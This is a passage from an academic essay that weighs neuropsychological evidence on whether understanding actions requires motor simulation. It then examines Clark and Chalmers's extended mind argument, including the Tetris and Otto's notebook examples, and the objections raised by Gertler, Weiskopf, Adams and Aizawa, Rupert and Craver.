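Other studies found the link that the strong theory predicts. Taylor, Evans and colleagues (2017) argued in *Dissociation between Semantic Representations for Motion and Action Verbs* that earlier researchers had confused performing an action with seeing something move. A person holding a cup is acting though nothing moves, while a crumbling biscuit moves without acting. They compared six stroke patients with 15 healthy people on verbs of both kinds. Patients with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere had trouble with verbs like "holding". Those with damage further back, in areas that process visible motion, had trouble with verbs like "flowing".

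This comparison is clever because a general language problem would probably affect both kinds of verb. But only three patients had damage confined to the front group's areas, and the researchers assigned one of them to that group partly because of her symptoms. Two of the three also scored 98% and 99% on tests of copying gestures and using objects, so any trouble they had with "holding" came without a noticeable loss of skilled movement. At most, these results support the idea that understanding such verbs uses brain areas near those for movement. They don't show that people must be able to perform an action to understand it.

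*Action Semantics at the Bottom of the Brain* describes a 33-year-old man with an abnormal growth in most of the right side of his cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. He was worse than eight healthy people at deciding which pictures of actions belong together, but not at the same task with objects. Differences in planning and attention didn't explain the result.

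Most of the evidence that movement and action understanding decline together comes from Parkinson's disease. As the disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, the movement areas at the front of the brain receive less input, and patients become slow and stiff. Many also have trouble with action verbs. They do worse than healthy people when they list things a person can do, name pictured actions or judge which verbs are similar.

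*Action/Verb processing* points out that medication lets researchers vary the movement problem within the same patient. Herrera and colleagues tested 34 people with Parkinson's on and off the drug levodopa. According to *Sequential production of motor-action verb subtypes in Parkinson's disease patients*, those on the drug produced more verbs for specific movements, such as "sew" and "knit", than for less specific ones, such as "swim" and "sleep". This fits a link between movement and verbs, but dopamine also affects attention and planning, which people need when they search their memories for words.

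People with Parkinson's often also have problems with attention and planning. *Action Fluency in Parkinson's Disease* reviews a study in which the patients who could list few actions also had lower scores for thinking in general. Verbs may be more demanding than nouns, so any decline might affect them first. *Narrative analysis in individuals with Parkinson's disease following intensive voice treatment* mentions a more telling result, that patients have the most trouble with verbs for the part of the body the disease has affected most. A general decline in thinking would not obviously make someone worse at arm words than at leg words.

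Researchers have also tested whether understanding a sentence affects movement. In some experiments, healthy people responded faster when their movement matched the one in a sentence they had just understood. *Cortical dynamics and subcortical signatures of motor-language coupling in Parkinson's disease* reports that this effect was weaker in people in the early stages of the disease. However, Morey and colleagues reported that when 18 laboratories repeated one version of the experiment with healthy people, none found a reliable effect. That makes it hard to know what ability, if any, the patients had lost.

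The Parkinson's studies are good evidence that movement systems are involved in processing action words. But they mostly show that patients do somewhat worse, which we should also expect if those systems help but aren't necessary.

### People born without arms

Brain damage rarely affects just one system. Studying people born without arms or hands avoids this problem, because their brains are otherwise typical but have never learned to control the missing limbs. The brain areas that would have controlled their arms control neighbouring parts of the body instead. If they recognise that someone is playing the guitar, they can't be doing it by simulating the movements of their own arms.

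Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested eight people born without arms or with shortened arms or partial hands, and 27 people with typical limbs. First they showed videos of an actress miming 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors. Viewers saw 14 progressively longer versions of each video, lasting from a third of a second to more than two seconds, and tried to name the action after each. A correct answer counted only if the viewer also named the action correctly in all the longer versions. The first group typically needed 4.3 versions and the second 4.7, so the people without typical limbs needed no more information to recognize the actions than the others did.

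But there was a difference in the second experiment, where the videos showed only 12 moving dots, placed on an actor's head and main joints. The table gives the typical number of actions people recognised out of 20, leaving out one participant who was also born without legs.

| | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| Typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

Both groups recognised almost all of the same arm actions when a real person performed them, so they were evidently familiar with the actions and had trouble only when the dots made them hard to see. The participant who had neither arms nor legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

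In an earlier study of five of these people, two did well with dots, so Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that observers could manage without simulation even then. Caramazza is one of the main critics of simulation theories, but he and Vannuscorps changed their minds after testing more participants. They now think that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and fall back on simulation when that fails.

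They suggest that simulation could help in two ways. It might keep a movement in mind for longer, as repeating a phone number under one's breath does with the number. People born without arms are worse at remembering hand positions, even for a few seconds. Or it might bring to mind the action the movement belongs to. Some people who can no longer recognise letters by sight after brain damage can still identify them by tracing their shapes with a finger.

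### Can the strong theory survive?

Defenders of the strong theory have a reasonable reply to each kind of evidence. Lesions rarely destroy an entire system, so patients such as AA and FP may have kept enough of their movement systems to simulate actions they could no longer perform. People born without arms never had the relevant systems, but they had their whole lives to develop another way of recognising actions, perhaps using vision to do what simulation does in everyone else.

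Neither reply covers both groups. An adult's brain can't reorganise as thoroughly as a newborn's, which *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* gives as a reason for studying people who lose an ability late. Surviving tissue can't explain how people recognise arm actions when their brains never learned to control arms. The strong theory therefore needs a different reply for each group, whereas Mahon and Caramazza's account explains both in the same way. J.R.'s case also counts against the surviving-tissue reply, because his recognition should have declined at least somewhat as the damage spread.

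Mahon and Caramazza's account has its own weakness, which is that it can explain either result. If understanding survives damage to the movement areas, they can say that concepts are abstract. If it suffers, they can say that the patient has lost a useful connection, or that the lesion also damaged the abstract concept. Their account would be easier to test if they specified how much losing a connection should affect understanding, and in which tasks. The experiment with dots is a start, because it identifies one condition in which simulation helps and another in which it apparently doesn't.

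Proietti, Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) also separate meaning from movement. In their synthesis, *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*, they describe three routes from seeing to acting. One converts an observed movement directly into the observer's own, which is how people copy meaningless gestures. Another uses stored knowledge of familiar actions, and the third uses their meaning. In a computer model, they reproduced the main features of five disorders by disturbing different parts of this system. The model shows how someone could lose the ability to carry out an action and still know what it is. It can also accommodate the correlations in large groups, because the routes normally work together. But the researchers built the model to fit patients neurologists had already described, so it isn't independent evidence that the brain works this way.

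The patients' successes make it unlikely that naming a tool or recognising a clearly visible action requires simulation. Simulation may still contribute to what people know about the details of a movement. In most recognition tests, patients identify the object someone is pretending to use, but AA's mistakes were in the position of his hand. He could have recognised hammering without knowing the correct grip. Garcea and colleagues suggest testing such patients with wrong answers that resemble their own errors. For example, AA might watch two people hammer, one of them with the grip AA would use, and say which one was doing it properly.

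## The argument that a notebook can be part of a mind

People can lose abilities through brain damage or spinal injury, but also by losing objects they depend on. Clark and Chalmers compared these two kinds of loss, reasoning about computers and notebooks as neurologists reason about lesions. They wrote that if someone solves problems with the help of an outside object and we take it away, the competence of the whole system will drop "just as it would if we removed part of its brain".

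Their argument about cognitive processes uses the video game Tetris, and their separate argument about beliefs uses Otto's notebook.

### Thinking with a button

In Tetris, the player turns and moves falling shapes to fill rows at the bottom of the screen. Clark and Chalmers imagine three people who have to judge whether a shape will fit into a gap. The first pictures the shape turning. The second can either do that or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does.

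Using the implant seems to be as much a part of thinking as picturing the shape. But the computer does the same work as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the head. Saying that this difference matters would assume that thinking happens only in the head, which is the point in dispute. *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence by Clark, adds the example of a Martian born with machinery like the implant. Clark thinks we would not hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental.

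The argument can be set out like this:

1. If a process outside the head would count as cognitive were it inside the head, it counts as cognitive where it is.
2. The computer's rotation of the shape would count as cognitive if it happened inside the player's head.
3. So when a player turns the shape on the screen to judge whether it fits, the rotation is part of the player's cognitive process.
4. The rotation happens outside the body, so some cognitive processes have parts outside the body.

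Premise 1 is known as the **parity principle**. To apply it, we imagine finding the outside process in someone's head and decide what we would call it there. The process doesn't have to resemble anything that human brains do.

Players have to press the button to make the shape land the right way round, but the argument applies only when they press it in order to think. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action epistemic if its main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable, and pragmatic if its main purpose is to bring the person physically closer to a goal. Tying a string round a finger as a reminder is epistemic.

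Kirsh and Maglio estimated that a quarter-turn on the screen takes as little as 0.1 seconds, plus about 0.2 to select the button, while a quarter-turn in the mind takes roughly one second. The one-second figure is shaky. It comes from a pilot study of three players, who pressed a button to show whether two shapes side by side matched or were mirror images. The times seem to include looking at the shapes and responding. In the plotted results, average times rise in a roughly straight line, from at least 0.6 seconds for shapes at the same angle to at most 1.3 seconds for shapes half a turn apart. The mental quarter-turn itself would then have added at most about 0.35 seconds, hardly more than the roughly 0.3 seconds needed to select the button and turn the shape on the screen.

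The argument doesn't depend on the button being faster, though, as long as players sometimes use it to think, and there is better evidence for that. A shape that looks different in each of its four positions should need zero, one, two or three turns equally often, or 1.5 on average, but players turned such shapes more than that. They also sometimes turned a shape while most of it was still hidden above the screen, especially when the visible part could have belonged to more than one shape.

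Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, point out that turning a half-hidden shape reveals something the player could not have worked out by thinking, so it is more like craning one's neck than calculating. Other extra moves may only mean that the player has changed their mind. In 173 games by 59 players, from beginners to experts, the best players made few moves that looked epistemic. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, discuss the idea that extra turns help by priming the player's memory. If so, a turn on the screen would be more like a hint than a piece of reasoning. Players may still use the button in place of mental rotation, but they do so less clearly and less often than philosophers' descriptions of the game suggest.

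Premise 2 is also open to doubt. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* points out that a Game Boy, a hand-held games console, running inside someone's skull would not be thinking merely because it was there. Picturing a turning shape is a conscious experience, while a screen only causes one. Clark and Chalmers therefore need to say that an inner device that causes conscious images is itself part of cognition. Many people would accept this about the parts of the brain that produce mental images, so the premise is defensible, but it isn't as obvious as the example makes it seem.

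Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive abilities are portable, whereas the button is available only at the console. They see some merit in this, but answer that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it, as a slide rule would be for an engineer who always carried one. This answer supports the case for the slide rule more than the case for the button, which is one reason their other example is a notebook that its owner carries everywhere.

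### Taking the object away

If a player does worse without the button while their brain stays the same, their performance depends on the button. Lesion studies don't make this comparison, so Clark and Chalmers's reasoning fills a gap.

It also shares a problem with lesion studies, in that it may not measure the ability in question. A player without the rotate button will lose at Tetris even if all of her thinking is in her head, because she can't turn the shapes to fit. A fairer test would let players rotate each shape only after committing to a place for it. If they then chose worse places, the button had been helping them decide.

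That still would not make the button part of their thinking. Gertler points out in *The Narrow Mind* that removing the pavement would also affect Otto's walk to the museum, and nobody thinks the pavement is part of his mind. The same problem arises inside the head. Cutting off the blood supply to the hippocampus ruins memory, but few people would call blood a part of remembering. We count the hippocampus as part of remembering because of what we think it does, and the effects of damage are only some of our evidence for that.

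Clark and Chalmers do say more than that the object is needed. They require that the person and the object affect each other, and that together they govern behaviour as cognition normally does. Most of the argument's weight rests on this second requirement. (Whether interacting closely with something can make it a part is a dispute of its own.)

### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

Clark and Chalmers imagine two people, Inga and Otto, who each hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. It seems clear that she believed the museum was there even before she recalled it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before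 he looked.

Gertler reconstructs the argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same part in explaining what he does as a belief stored in his brain.
2. Beliefs stored in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same part in explaining what a person does as one of their mental states is itself one of their mental states.
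4. So the entry is one of Otto's mental states.
5. Whatever contains some of a person's mental states is part of their mind, so Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

The main support for step 1 is an appeal to simplicity. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. We could explain Otto's in the same way. Or we could say that he wanted to see the exhibition, believed the address was in his notebook, and had 53rd Street written there. Clark and Chalmers think the second explanation takes "one step too many", and that we would have to repeat the extra step for nearly everything Otto does.

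They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but long ago wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Otto will walk to 53rd Street and his twin to 51st. If we explain this by a difference in their beliefs, that difference can't be in their heads, which are the same until they open their notebooks. Changing one entry resembles a very small brain lesion, though few lesions are selective enough to alter one thing that a person does and nothing else.

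Clark and Chalmers say that we ought to use the word "belief" in this way because the wider concept would be more unified and would explain more. They don't claim that people already use it this way, so finding it odd to say that Otto believes the address isn't enough to refute them.

### Which notebooks count

Being able to look up a sentence in a library is not enough to make it one of a person's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. For each feature, the last column of this table gives an example that lacks it.

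| Feature | In Otto's case | What lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | A guidebook he used once |
| Easy access | He can get at the information without difficulty | A book on a shelf at home |
| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he reads there without checking it | A stranger's opinion |
| Past endorsement | The entry is there because he once consciously accepted it | An entry that a prankster added |

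Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs from things they perceived without noticing, or from someone tampering with their memories. Clark leaves it off his later list. Without this requirement, if a prankster changes the entry in Otto's notebook to 51st Street during the night, Otto apparently acquires a new belief about the museum while asleep. This is strange but not absurd, because if someone could alter Inga's memory overnight, we might well say that she woke up with a false belief.

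There is also a counterexample to the third feature. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a blog post, describes a man called Dotto who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. Dotto seems to remember the names even though he doesn't endorse them. This doesn't refute Clark and Chalmers, because they didn't claim that every belief must have all four features. They said only that the word "belief" applies less clearly as more of the features are missing.

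### Four differences between Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers challenge their critics to find an important difference, other than location, between the notebook and biological memory. They discuss several candidates.

Someone could steal Otto's notebook, so his information seems less secure than Inga's. Clark and Chalmers answer that a surgeon could interfere with Inga's brain, or she could drink too much. This is a good reply, because a belief doesn't have to be safe to exist. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a related worry, that notebooks are in a public space where other people may want to deceive us, so we have to be on our guard in a way we aren't with our own memories. Clark answers that Otto isn't on his guard. If he began to suspect forgery and check each entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

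Otto also can't use the notebook in the shower or in the dark. Clark and Chalmers compare this to Inga being asleep, when we still say that she believes things. The comparison is not quite fair, because a sleeping person can't act on any of her beliefs, while Otto in the shower is awake and could be asked for the address. A better comparison is Inga when her mind goes blank. We don't usually say that she has stopped believing something because she can't recall it for ten minutes, so the reply works if Otto loses access to the notebook only briefly and rarely.

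The link between Otto and his notebook is slower and narrower than the links inside a brain. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, so she recalls things less efficiently. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. The example is convincing as far as speed goes, since people do vary in how quickly they remember.

The reply about perception is the weakest. Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga doesn't have to look at anything. Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them stays inside the system and so isn't really perceived. They add that the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, yet they are still memories. But the robot doesn't need to point its eyes at anything to see them, so the example shows that remembering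 can feel like seeing without showing that looking at a notebook can be remembering.

Chalmers no longer defends the claim that Otto doesn't perceive the notebook. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, he calls it "something of a stretch" and accepts that Otto sees the notebook. He now thinks the strongest objection to the extended mind is that the mind consists of what happens between perception and action. Clark's example of Diva helps to explain the objection's appeal. After brain damage, Diva can no longer do division, and a silicon circuit wired to her brain restores the ability. Many critics accept that the circuit is part of her thinking, although it is outside her body. They may therefore object to Otto's case more because he has to read the notebook than because it is outside his body.

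Chalmers answers that stored information can explain what people do in much the same way whether or not they access it by sight, so we should be willing to revise our idea of where the mind stops. This is a reason to take the extended mind seriously, but it doesn't show that the ordinary boundary is wrong. A critic can accept that the notebook explains Otto's route and still think we should distinguish remembering an address from reading it.

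### Does Otto only know where to look?

The most common objection is that, before he looks, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. This leads him to look it up, and only then does he form a belief about where the museum is. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address, then consulting it and discovering that the museum is on 53rd Street. We don't, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it. Clark thinks Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it in the same way.

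The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that Otto's case is like Inga's in *Where is my mind?* (2009), his review of a later book by Clark. Ordinary remembering can't require Inga to consult a memory about her memory, because she would first have to consult yet another memory, and so on without end. But Otto does open his notebook between wanting to go and setting off. Fodor is right about this. The extra step in the longer explanation describes something that happened, so leaving it out doesn't obviously improve the explanation.

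Auf der Straße, in *Simply Extended Mind*, asks how we would explain the rest of Otto's behaviour, such as buying a notebook and carrying it everywhere. The natural answer is that he knows he forgets things and doesn't know where places are. If we also say that he has known the museum's address all along, we have to explain how he can both know it and need to look it up.

If Otto realises on the bus that he has left the notebook at home, he will probably go back for it, while someone who believed that the museum was on 53rd Street would stay on the bus. Clark could reply that this is one of the rare interruptions, like Inga's mind going blank. Even so, the shorter explanation is simpler only for some of what Otto does. It explains well enough why he turned into 53rd Street and not 51st, but not why he went home first.

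### Entries that don't keep up

Weiskopf (2008) makes a different objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, which is that notebook entries don't update automatically when their owner learns something new. In his example, Waldo has a patchy memory and writes down some things but not others. He has written in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. He then hears that a demolition crew has knocked the museum down, and he remembers this but doesn't write it down. If he had kept the two older pieces of information in his head, he would have stopped believing them more or less automatically, but the sentences in the notebook stay as they are.

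Weiskopf argues that beliefs normally adjust to one another, and that this is part of what makes them beliefs. If so, notebook entries don't play the role of beliefs and step 1 of the argument is false. If we insist that the entries are beliefs, then Waldo believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists. The problem gets worse as notebooks get bigger, because the owner is less likely to remember what else is in them. Weiskopf allows that a device could be part of someone's mind if it updated itself along with the person's other beliefs, or if the person diligently revised every page, but he thinks that few people, if any, have such minds.

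This objection is stronger than the ones about theft or speed, because a person's beliefs usually adjust to one another and notebook entries don't. People do have some inconsistent beliefs, and may set off for a shop they know has closed, but that is a lapse. An old notebook entry stays as it was, even when a newer one contradicts it, unless someone corrects it.

Replying to a similar point by Terry Dartnall, Clark accepts that notebook entries, unlike memories, don't shift and merge in storage. He thinks it is enough that a retrieved entry guides Otto's reasoning and behaviour as a retrieved memory would. He and Chalmers favour a coarse description of belief's role, which requires that a person trust the information and that it guide their choices in roughly the usual ways. Clark admits that he doesn't know how to persuade people whose intuitions differ. His admission seems right, because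 Otto's entry does part of what a belief does, and we can't tell from the example alone whether that part is enough.

### A rival parity principle

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* also challenges the parity principle by reversing it. Under the rival principle, a process inside the head isn't cognitive if it wouldn't count as cognitive outside the head. We don't ordinarily regard an unread sentence in a notebook as a mental state, so under this principle Inga's memory of the address isn't one either until she thinks of it. According to the paper, Clark and Chalmers chose their own principle over this one because they already believed that minds could extend. Fodor made a similar complaint, though he admitted that rejecting the parity principle because minds are internal also begs the question.

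The two principles are less opposed than they look. Both imply that moving a process across the skull can't change whether it is cognitive. Clark and Chalmers begin with the judgement that Inga's stored memory is mental and conclude that Otto's entry is too. Their opponent begins with the judgement that Otto's entry isn't mental and draws the corresponding conclusion about Inga. The real disagreement is over which of these judgements to trust, and neither principle can settle that. The following claims can't all be true:

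- Location by itself makes no difference to whether something is a mental state.
- Inga's stored memory is a mental state.
- Otto's entry plays the same role as Inga's stored memory, and this role is what makes her memory a mental state.
- Otto's entry is not a mental state.

Clark and Chalmers reject the last claim, and Fodor and Weiskopf reject the claim about roles. Anyone who thinks minds are internal by definition rejects the claim about location, but must then explain why the skull should matter so much. The remaining option, denying that Inga's stored memory is a mental state, has a serious defender even though it sounds desperate.

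### Gertler's narrower mind

Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, defends versions of the parity principle and agrees that the notebook plays a role relevantly like that of stored memory. She rejects step 2, the assumption that stored beliefs are mental states. On her view, the mind in the strict sense consists only of what a person is currently thinking and experiencing. The address is in Otto's mind only while he reads it, and in Inga's only while she recalls it.

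Gertler's draft, *The Narrow Mind*, gives three reasons for preferring this to an extended mind. One is that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only by affecting his current thoughts. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street just as Otto does, whatever was written in his notebook. This is a good answer to the claim that the notebook directly affects behaviour. But stored memories also often affect behaviour through current thoughts, so if the point counts against the notebook, it counts against them too, as Gertler accepts.

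She also imagines Elsa, who has handed control of her thoughts to a demon. The demon is always present, its messages reach her without effort, she can't help accepting them, and she agreed to the arrangement in advance. The arrangement seems to have all four features, yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, we want to say yes. Clark and Chalmers could reply that a demon who inserts thoughts at whim doesn't play the role of any particular stored belief, whereas Otto's entry reliably supplies the address when he wants to go to the museum. The example does show that the four features are not enough without that role.

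Finally, Otto might share his notebook with his twin brother Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's, each trusting the other's entries as much as his own. They would then share a single belief rather than hold two matching ones, and Ingo could find out what Otto believed the same way Otto does, by reading the notebook. Gertler thinks this conflicts with the idea that we each have special access to our own mind. Clark replies that this privacy may be an accident of how brains are built. His memories would still be his, he argues, even if scientists invented a way for someone else to tap into them. The reply is plausible for stored memories, which nobody experiences until they recall them.

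Gertler's view leaves very little of a person. Clark and Chalmers object that it reduces the self to a bundle of passing states with nothing to hold them together. Clark makes the same complaint about Keith Butler's suggestion that outside objects aren't part of the mind because the brain always makes the final decision. Much of the brain doesn't make final decisions either, and if only the part that does counted, the mind might shrink to the frontal lobes.

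Gertler answers by comparing a person's thoughts to cars from one factory. The cars belong together because the same factory made them, although the factory isn't a car. Similarly, a person's thoughts might belong together because they come from one continuing organism, even if the organism's stored information isn't part of the mind. This explains what connects the thoughts, but it still implies that someone in a dreamless sleep has no beliefs in the strict sense, and most people would find that at least as hard to accept as the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

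Gertler's view would also change what some brain damage shows. H.M. still knew his old address after his operation. On her view, that knowledge was part of his mind only while he was thinking about it, so a lesion that destroyed the stored memory would have removed something his mind used. She agrees with Clark and Chalmers that losing a notebook can be like losing brain tissue, but she doesn't count either the notebook or the stored memory as part of the mind.

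## Needing something and having it as a part

Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because of what it does for him. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think people who argue this way confuse affecting someone's thinking with being part of it.

### The coupling-constitution charge

Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which Clark, asked why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, answers that it was coupled to a mathematician. Two things are coupled when changes in one lead to changes in the other. Adams and Aizawa argue that an object isn't part of someone's mind just because it is coupled to them, and they call the mistake of concluding that it is the **coupling-constitution fallacy**. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscle. In a blog post, Aizawa (2010) quotes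 another of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip expands and contracts with the temperature of the room and is connected to the air conditioning, but only the strip expands and contracts.

These examples show that coupling alone doesn't make one thing part of another. Clark agrees, and says he never thought otherwise. He counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it has the features he and Chalmers listed and guides what Otto does. Adams and Aizawa say that by this reasoning, a rock would be part of someone's memory if that person always carried and trusted it. But a rock contains no information about where the museum is, so it couldn't guide anyone there.

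Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, also applies the joke to a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex. The question is why the cell thought it was looking at a spiral, and the answer is that it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, yet the cell is certainly part of how the monkey sees. The parts of a thinking system don't have to think, so the absurdity of a thinking pencil doesn't show that a pencil can't be part of someone's calculating.

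He adds that coupling matters inside the head too. Even if some things are suited by nature to be parts of a mind, something has to determine whose mind each belongs to, and it is hard to see what could do this except their connections. A hippocampus kept in a jar, for example, isn't part of anyone's memory. This is a good point, but it shows only that every part of a mind must be coupled to the rest, not that everything coupled in the way Clark describes is a part. Adams and Aizawa think we can't settle whether such things are parts without an account of what makes a process cognitive.

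Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the step from coupling to constitution more boldly. She says it is no fallacy, because the main claim of the extended view is that coupling is our best guide to where a cognitive system ends. The nerve may not be part of the muscle, but both are parts of a neuromuscular system. Otto and his notebook may well form a system too, but it could be Otto's mind or only a man with a useful notebook. Piredda is right that defenders of the extended view needn't be making a logical mistake, but her critics can still deny that coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system ends.

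Don Ross and James Ladyman object to the distinction itself. In *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences* (2010), they argue that sciences such as physics and economics don't use it. For example, an economist may treat the price of oil as an outside influence in one model and as something to explain in another, without supposing that the economy's boundaries have changed. Their reasons are also partly philosophical. According to *the extended mind and coupling* (2015), they regard relations as more fundamental than objects, so that what matters about a hydrogen atom is how the electron and proton are related.

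In *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), Aizawa replies that "constitute" has at least two meanings, one of which is to be among the parts that give rise to a process. Scientists seem to use that idea. Whatever physicists do, neuroscientists try to work out which structures are components of memory and which only keep the brain alive. The objection would also undermine Clark's position if it succeeded. If there is no real difference between being part of thinking and affecting it, then the claim that the notebook is part of Otto's mind means only that it affects him, which nobody denies.

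### Rupert's embedded alternative

Robert Rupert accepts that people rely on their surroundings much more than psychologists used to assume. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could search for something that matches a detailed mental picture of his friend, but he only needs to look for signs of life. The absence of other people saves him a great deal of mental work. The embedded view can explain this without treating the room as part of his mind.

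Rupert thinks the embedded view can explain the other evidence equally well, and that we should prefer it because it requires fewer changes to what we already believe. He also rejects the idea that surroundings must be part of thinking if we can't understand thinking without them. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

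Rupert then raises a problem for the four features that Clark and Chalmers list. Suppose Otto can always call directory enquiries, and automatically believes whatever number the operator gives him. This arrangement has the first three features, so Otto apparently already has beliefs about thousands of strangers' phone numbers. Clark and Chalmers could avoid this conclusion by insisting on the fourth feature, that Otto once consciously accepted the information. But that acceptance took place in his head, so what happens inside him would have a special status after all. Rupert admits that this is consistent with the extended view, but he thinks it makes the notebook look more like something Otto's mind uses than a part of it.

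Rupert's main evidence comes from experiments on memory. In one, volunteers learn a list of married couples, including John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that everyone has divorced and remarried, and that John's wife is now Mary. Volunteers learn the new couples more slowly than they would learn a list of new names, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes down both lists and consults the second should not have this trouble. In another experiment, people remembered that "cow" went with "ball" better if they made up their own sentence connecting the words than if they read one. Where the sentence came from shouldn't matter to someone who can look up the answer. Rupert did not test people with notebooks, but his predictions about them are hard to doubt.

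He concludes that a notebook and a human memory are different kinds of thing. We could define memory as any way of having access to information, which would include both, but that definition would explain very little. A woman who lived in a library would have access to everything in its books, but to explain how quickly she answered a question, we would need to know whether she remembered the answer or had to look it up.

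Piredda replies that the peculiarities of human memory shouldn't decide what counts as memory. If an animal could learn about John's second marriage without interference from what it had learned about his first, we would still say that it had memory. This seems right, but Rupert can still ask what the broader category is good for.

A stronger reply is that parts of a system usually differ from one another. The hippocampus and the frontal lobes, for example, work differently, but both contribute to remembering. If Otto never confuses Sally with Mary because he writes everything down, an explanation of his accuracy has to mention the notebook precisely because it works differently from a brain. Rupert's experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the notebook does the same job as a stored memory, which Clark and Chalmers need for their argument about Otto, but much weaker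 evidence against the claim that it does a different job in the same process.

Rupert would also mention the notebook in explaining Otto's accuracy, but as something Otto uses. The two views then predict the same scores, so the case for the embedded view depends on its being more conservative. Rupert gives a practical reason for conservatism. A child learns to walk on many floors and to talk with many people, and psychologists need to follow the same child through all these changes. This is a good reason to study people as separate from their surroundings when the surroundings keep changing, but it has less force for Otto, who has carried the same notebook for years.

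### Heart, hippocampus and notebook

Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, and H.M. couldn't learn his new address after losing much of his hippocampus. But people also stop remembering within seconds if their heart stops, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate thinks the heart is part of remembering. So Otto's need for his notebook doesn't prove that his mind extends into it, nor does H.M.'s operation prove that memory is only in the brain.

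Neuroscientists still treat the hippocampus as a component of memory and the heart as a background condition. The philosopher Carl Craver tried to explain the difference in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) by looking at how they experiment. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate his test, known as **mutual manipulability**. It has three conditions:

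- **Parthood:** the thing is part of the whole system.
- **Change from below:** some change to what the thing does changes what the whole does.
- **Change from above:** some change to what the whole does changes what the thing does.

Their example is a tiny worm that backs away when something touches its head. If researchers silence a particular nerve cell, the worm no longer backs away, and if they stimulate the cell, the worm backs away. These are changes from below. Researchers can also touch the worm's head and record the cell firing as the worm retreats, which is a change from above. Lesion studies test only for change from below, and brain scans of people doing a task mostly test for change from above.

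We seem to lack the second kind of evidence for the heart. The table shows how the test applies to someone remembering an address they learned recently.

| | Is it part of the whole? | Does changing it change the remembering? | Does remembering change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes, if the whole is the person; no, if it is the brain | Yes, stopping it ends all remembering | Not much, and not in a way that depends on the address |
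| Hippocampus | Yes | Yes, damage to it can prevent recall after a delay | Yes, its activity changes during recall |
| Notebook | Only if the whole includes the notebook | Yes, a different entry sends Otto to a different street | Yes, Otto opens it and turns to the entry |

The hippocampus meets all the conditions. The heart fails, or nearly fails, the last one, although a difficult or upsetting memory can make it beat faster. Craver counted the heart as a background condition, but his rules don't quite justify this. Under these rules, a thing is not a component if neither kind of change is possible, but the question remains open if only one is possible.

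The notebook does better than the heart because it meets both conditions about change, and one could test this on a real person with a diary. Whether it meets all the conditions depends on whether it is part of the whole.

### Two objections to the test

Everyone agrees that the nerve cell is part of the worm, but whether the notebook is part of the whole that remembers is disputed in Otto's case. If the whole is everything inside Otto's skin, the notebook fails the test before anyone does an experiment. If the whole is Otto together with his notebook, the notebook passes, but a defender of the brain-bound view would not agree that this larger whole is what remembers. The test can tell us which parts of a system matter once we know where the system ends, but we don't know where it ends in Otto's case.

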